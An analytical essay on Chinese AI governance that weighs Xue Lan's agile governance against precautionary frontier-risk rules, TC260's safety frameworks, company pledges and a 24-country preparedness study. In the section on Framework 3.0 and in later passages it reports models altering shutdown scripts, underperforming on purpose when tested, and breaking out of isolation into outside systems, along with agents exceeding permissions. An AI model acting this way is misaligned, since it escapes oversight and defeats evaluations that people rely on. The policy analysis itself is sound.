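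Cars became safer through learning by doing, with many crashes along the way. This worked because a crash, however awful for the people in it, was easy to see and left everyone else able to improve the rules. One bad driver couldn't make every other car crash. AI is different because people can copy a system millions of times, along with any dangerous fault in it.

In the same speech, Xue called for auditing, certification, liability rules and sandboxes, with safeguards running from a system's design through its operation, so it would be unfair to conclude that he wants to wait for AI's equivalent of car crashes. He also said in the July interview that new problems "cannot be addressed by relying on past experience", which is a good reason not to use the car as a guide to loss of control over AI.

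### Precaution in Xue's own record

Xue's most obvious reply is his exception for clear danger to public interests, but that exception doesn't go far enough. It permits heavy punishment, which comes after someone has done something wrong. It also requires the danger to be clear, and the danger from a new frontier system may become clear only when it is too late to act.

The July interview is more useful. Xue agreed that global governance was largely about preparing for problems before they occur, and called such preparation essential. He insisted that humanity keep ultimate control over AI. Asked whether a pause in development could work, he didn't answer directly, but described the danger of AI continuously improving itself without further involvement from human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. This is a prohibition,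 and trying out that kind of self-improvement and revising the rule afterwards would be pointless.

The *Science* paper gives the most developed answer, proposing that governments adopt policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would apply at once if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that their system keeps risks within acceptable limits. Governments would set those limits and employ experts to check the case. They would also need to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict the systems' autonomy, or halt their development and deployment.

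This deals with much of the problem in the worked example, because officials decide what to do before the disaster. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that tests can sometimes show that a system has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one. A trigger that depends on a test may not go off when it should. They recommend large safety margins and a requirement that developers open their systems to outside auditors from the start of development.

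Xue also signed two statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. According to IDAIS, the signatories in Beijing in March 2024 proposed red lines, including bans on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators.

In Venice that September, the signatories turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out emergency agreements under which national safety authorities would register models, report incidents, and agree on tripwires and contingency plans. Developers would have to make a high-confidence safety case before deploying a model above a stated capability threshold. The signatories suggested that states could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training.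 Models below the early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing.

Xue may have gone further. Zeng Yi, who spoke alongside him in Washington, said they had both joined a call to stop superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing it until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Zeng's remark appears in the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

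### An extension or a separate rule?

One could see these commitments as agile governance taken to its logical conclusion. Measures tied to capability milestones are partial, tighten or loosen as AI changes, and leave most uses of AI alone, much as tiered and classified regulation does. Bengio and colleagues want "fast-acting, tech savvy" institutions and warn against inflexible laws that quickly become outdated, a position close to Xue's own. The "policy reserves" in his August 2026 article with Chen Ying could include triggers of this sort.

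Inclusive prudence, however, gives a new product the benefit of the doubt, whereas Bengio and colleagues refuse to treat coming frontier systems as "safe unless proven unsafe" and put the burden of proof on the developer. Under agile governance, a regulator acts, observes the results and corrects. Under Bengio and colleagues' approach, the regulator has to hold back a system before there are any results to observe. That is a precautionary rule, and it is clearer to call it that than to call it agile.

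A company that helps officials write ordinary rules must apply for their permission when its model crosses a threshold, and they must be willing to refuse. If they see refusal as another policy tool they can adjust, they will come under pressure to relax it, especially when a competitor is ahead.

Agile methods are still useful alongside the precautionary rule. A government can issue its first thresholds within months, learn from tests and near misses, and revise the thresholds as the science improves. But it can't safely let a system cross a threshold to find out what happens. The argument for agile governance therefore holds for frontier risks only with its sixth step replaced: where officials can't expect to find and fix a gap in time, they decide in advance which actions developers may not take without proof of safety.

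### Why China and the United States would need to cooperate

A national threshold binds only companies under that country's jurisdiction. As Xue said in 2024, Beijing can regulate Chinese businesses but not American ones. A developer that stops at a threshold may also fall behind a foreign rival that doesn't. According to the Institute for AI International Governance, Xue told the Washington meeting that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", and proposed joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols.

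Xiao also warns that if an AI system accidentally causes a cyber incident, the other country may mistake it for a deliberate attack and have little time to check. She would start by having both governments designate emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller system for crisis communication. She thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals is the most promising subject for early cooperation.

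Neither scholar expects this to be easy. Xue told *People's Daily* in July that there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States on AI governance for now. Xiao criticized both governments, writing that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls, and that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the talks the two had agreed in May to hold.

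## What China's rules do about frontier risks

China can regulate its own developers without an agreement with Washington, and its leaders have already adopted some of Xue's vocabulary. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Zhang and colleagues report that a month later, in a white paper on national security, the State Council promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for technologies such as AI. Since then officials have written a good deal about frontier risks but have set relatively few requirements for addressing them.

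### Three frameworks in three years

The best evidence of agility is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a guide to AI risks and the measures against them from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 9 September 2024 and issued replacements on 15 September 2025 and 14 September 2026.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covered flaws in the technology, dangers in its use and indirect effects on society. It mentioned, as an extreme scenario, AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control. But Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as more of a "declaration" of goals and principles.

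The second version covered frontier risks in more depth. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The drafters warned that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

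The first two principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) are inclusive prudence and agile governance. TC260 wrote the framework with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee wants regulators to tolerate new research and uses, give them room for error in sandboxes, and "run alongside" the technology. The framework grades risks by the setting, the scale of use and the system's level of intelligence. Most of the new material concerns AI agents and robots. Agents may exceed their permissions, pursue a hijacked goal or act on a corrupted memory, and robots can injure people.

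The drafters also describe reported cases of models misbehaving. Some models altered shutdown scripts to keep working, and others performed badly on purpose once they detected a test. In a few cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of isolation and into real outside systems. This is a good example of learning by doing, since the committee used failures that people had noticed and survived. However, the drafters are milder than Xue on AI that improves itself. He called it a stage to avoid, while they ask for attention and vigilance. They also write of "researching" shared norms for catastrophic risks, which suggests that the norms don't exist yet.

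The safety framework is voluntary. The law professor Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the third version a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies, and thinks that following it will help companies win users' trust. The third version also lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open-source models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These prohibitions aren't binding, though a regulator could make them so later.

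In the same interview, Wen describes the three versions as governing in "small, fast steps". TC260 can revise its advice every September partly because the advice has no legal force and nobody risks a fine when it changes. The Interim Measures, which do bind companies, still date from 2023. Even yearly revision is slow compared with the pace of change that Xue describes. TC260 has released each version during the annual national cybersecurity week, so the timing may depend as much on that event as on changes in the technology.

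Testing has not kept up with the documents either. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical support centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Without good tests, regulators who work alongside developers may detect few of these problems.

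### What binds developers, and over what

China's main instruments differ in legal force and in how closely they deal with catastrophic misuse or loss of control:

| Instrument | Legal force | Main concern | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Content and users' rights | No specific test |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised October 2025 | Binding | Network and data security | General language on AI risk |
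| GB/T 45654, April 2025 | Recommended standard | Content, fairness, rights, reliability | No catastrophic-risk tests |
| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Government plan | Disasters and other emergencies | AI incidents on the list |
| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Policy opinions | Agents' development and use | Closer to loss of control than content rules |
| Company commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | Voluntary | Testing and risk management | Misuse in frontier fields, from 2025 |
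| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Voluntary | All AI risks | Both, by name |

The standard GB/T 45654 sets concrete criteria for the security assessment that the Interim Measures require, so companies have good reason to follow it even though it is formally only a recommendation. A provider must first document that its training data complies with the rules, that its staff labelled the data properly and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. The model must then pass an assessment covering 31 categories of risk, including forbidden content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct and unreliable answers.

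In a February 2024 draft, TC260 also told providers to pay attention to long-term dangers, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help people make biological or chemical weapons. But the current assessment has no set of tests for catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues cite scholars who find that content safety is the common concern of China's AI rules, and an Asia Society analysis that places control of information first in the government's unstated ranking of risks. So the government is willing to hold back a model before release, mostly because of the content it might produce.

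The revised Cybersecurity Law and the emergency plan add less than one might expect. Legislators added language to the law on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on supervising AI security. This could support stricter rules, but it doesn't specify which models developers must withhold. The emergency plan lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for "mass monitoring and prevention". Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks. The listing does show concern, but the plan doesn't set safety requirements for models.

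TC260 supplied some of the missing detail in September 2025 with guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI. They divide incidents, which include cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten types and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare for emergencies, watch for them, respond and recover, following the four phases of China's general emergency system.

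Regulators were most agile in responding to AI agents. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that OpenClaw, an agent tool Xue discussed the following month, had unclear trust boundaries and could take unauthorised actions. In March the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand its user and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents in real time and be ready to shut them down.

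On 8 May three government bodies issued a policy on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes it as the first Chinese document to treat agents systematically as something to govern in their own right, whereas earlier regulation focused on generative AI, content and data. The policy is a set of "opinions", which in China usually guide government departments and carry no penalties of their own.

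Officials went from a first warning to a national policy in about three months. This is a good example of the agile governance Xue recommends, and it worked on problems that users could see and mostly undo, such as deleted emails. A system that nobody can shut down would be a far more serious problem.

### Company promises and red lines

Chinese companies have made promises that go beyond the law. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. The tests would include red teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, and alignment checks of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. A new version of the pledge in July 2025 added a promise to assess the risk of abuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

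It is hard to tell how well they have kept these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations. Western companies have broken promises too. Of the 20 companies that agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had not done so by the end of 2025.

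In July 2025, Concordia AI and the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers. It uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches it should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead the developer to restrict further development or public release.

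The framework contains detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One biological red line concerns models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful agents. Developers would use published tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills to see how close a model is to that line. They would also forecast a model's abilities before building it, assess it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. The two organisations released a second version in July 2026.

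This is the sort of advance decision that the argument from irreversible harm supports. But compliance is voluntary, and it requires a developer that finds its model has crossed a red line to act against its commercial interest.

### A proposal to make the tests compulsory

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules on assessment and incident reporting mostly address content and ordinary security, while measures to prevent a catastrophe during research and development remain underdeveloped. They compare the preventive measures they want to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They do not criticize agile governance, which they call the dominant framework in Chinese scholarship on AI governance. They credit the 2024 article by Xue, Jia and Zhao, which more than 80 works have cited, with laying the intellectual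 foundation for tiered and classified regulation. Two of the paper's six authors are affiliated with Tsinghua, Xue's university.

Their remedy is the frontier safety policy, in which a developer commits in advance to take stated safety measures if its model reaches stated dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might name as its threshold the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and test its models for this at set intervals. If a model reached the threshold, the developer would apply the measures it had already chosen, such as stronger protection against theft, tighter limits on access or a decision not to release the model. The American company Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

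Zhang and colleagues would build this into the existing approval process. A provider applying for registration would have to include a frontier safety policy that sets several thresholds above its current model's abilities. The model would also have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, perhaps the ones the Shanghai laboratory has developed. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, or could impose particular safeguards.

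The proposal is practical because officials already run the registration process and companies already know it. Officials could start with a few tests and add more each year, much as TC260 revises its framework. But registration, like the Interim Measures, covers only services for the public, so a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal use without being registered. The escape during testing that Xiao Qian described is an example. To cover such cases, China would need to impose duties on companies when they develop a model as well as when they launch one.

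Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier safety policies work best against dangers that people can foresee and measure, and that these policies depend on honest companies and good tests. Voluntary policies may not last, either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the difficulty of acting alone. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put such duties into law.

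The European Union and California have partly addressed frontier risks. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must write a safety framework that includes at least one risk tier no current model has reached. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law mainly requires transparency and lets companies set their own thresholds. China arguably has the stronger tool because it reviews many models before release, but the EU and California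 address catastrophic risks more directly.

### Weak spots in 24 countries

Many governments have the same trouble turning documents into working controls. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, compares how prepared 24 countries are for frontier risks. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The listed contributors include Xue and staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, but the study does not represent any individual's views.

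The researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and gave each indicator one of five grades. The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Questions about implementation required records of enforcement, exercises or other action, not just the adoption of a rule. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence, which could penalise a well-prepared but secretive government.

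Countries did best on institutions, where 51 per cent of the grades were in the top two, compared with 34 per cent for technical safety and evaluation. Accountability, which includes responsibility for agents and open models, had 27 per cent. Only five of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for limiting risk when companies deploy AI, and only six had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The shortage of reporting arrangements is a problem for agile governance, because regulators can't learn from failures that nobody reports to them.

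The study publishes no overall score or ranking for China or any other country. As a group, the eight upper-middle-income countries, including China, needed to improve most on accountability and international coordination. That average is weak evidence about China, whose AI industry is far larger than those of the other seven.

For risks that are both urgent and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference study recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over or shut down a system. It advises caution in both researching and deploying superintelligence until developers have established adequate safety and control. That is considerably more precautionary than what "light tools first" usually means.

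### Sector rules or a general law

Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University defend the piecemeal approach in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They want rules for particular sectors and problems first, and a comprehensive AI law once conditions are right. They argue that AI poses very different risks in different industries, so a single law covering them all would tend to be too general, and that legislators can meanwhile learn what works from court cases, local laws and pilot programmes.

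Their immediate priorities are to remove barriers to AI development and fill gaps in the rules on data, intellectual property and liability. Over the next three to five years, they would also give some rules on algorithm registration and security assessment a higher legal rank, making them easier to enforce. They want "clear safety red lines", but they do not list dangerous capabilities as a separate item.

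The case for acting sooner is that frontier risks cut across sectors. The same general-purpose model could help with a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an everyday task like a tax return, and the health or transport ministry can't govern all of those uses. Zhang and colleagues argue that a law would give emergency preparedness a firmer basis than standards can. They point to a model law from a research group at Zhi's own academy, which would require providers to assess risks before and during deployment and manage them through a system set up in advance. Some people in the industry would welcome a general law too. Another group of scholars, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, wrote in *Science* that China's approach had helped innovation but that a consolidated law would make the rules clearer and more consistent.

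The State Council put AI legislation in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but Zhang and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the national legislature had yet to pass a law intended to regulate AI. The State Council's 2026 plan called for faster progress, according to the policy brief *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In November the World Internet Conference study still described China as developing targeted rules for generative AI, AI content labelling, agents and human-like chatbots.

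For frontier risks, China doesn't have to choose between the two positions. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a short binding rule for them would be as targeted as anything Zhi and Dai propose. It could require tests for dangerous capabilities during development, set the first red lines and name the official who can stop a training run. The government produced the Interim Measures quickly, which suggests that it could do the same with this rule.
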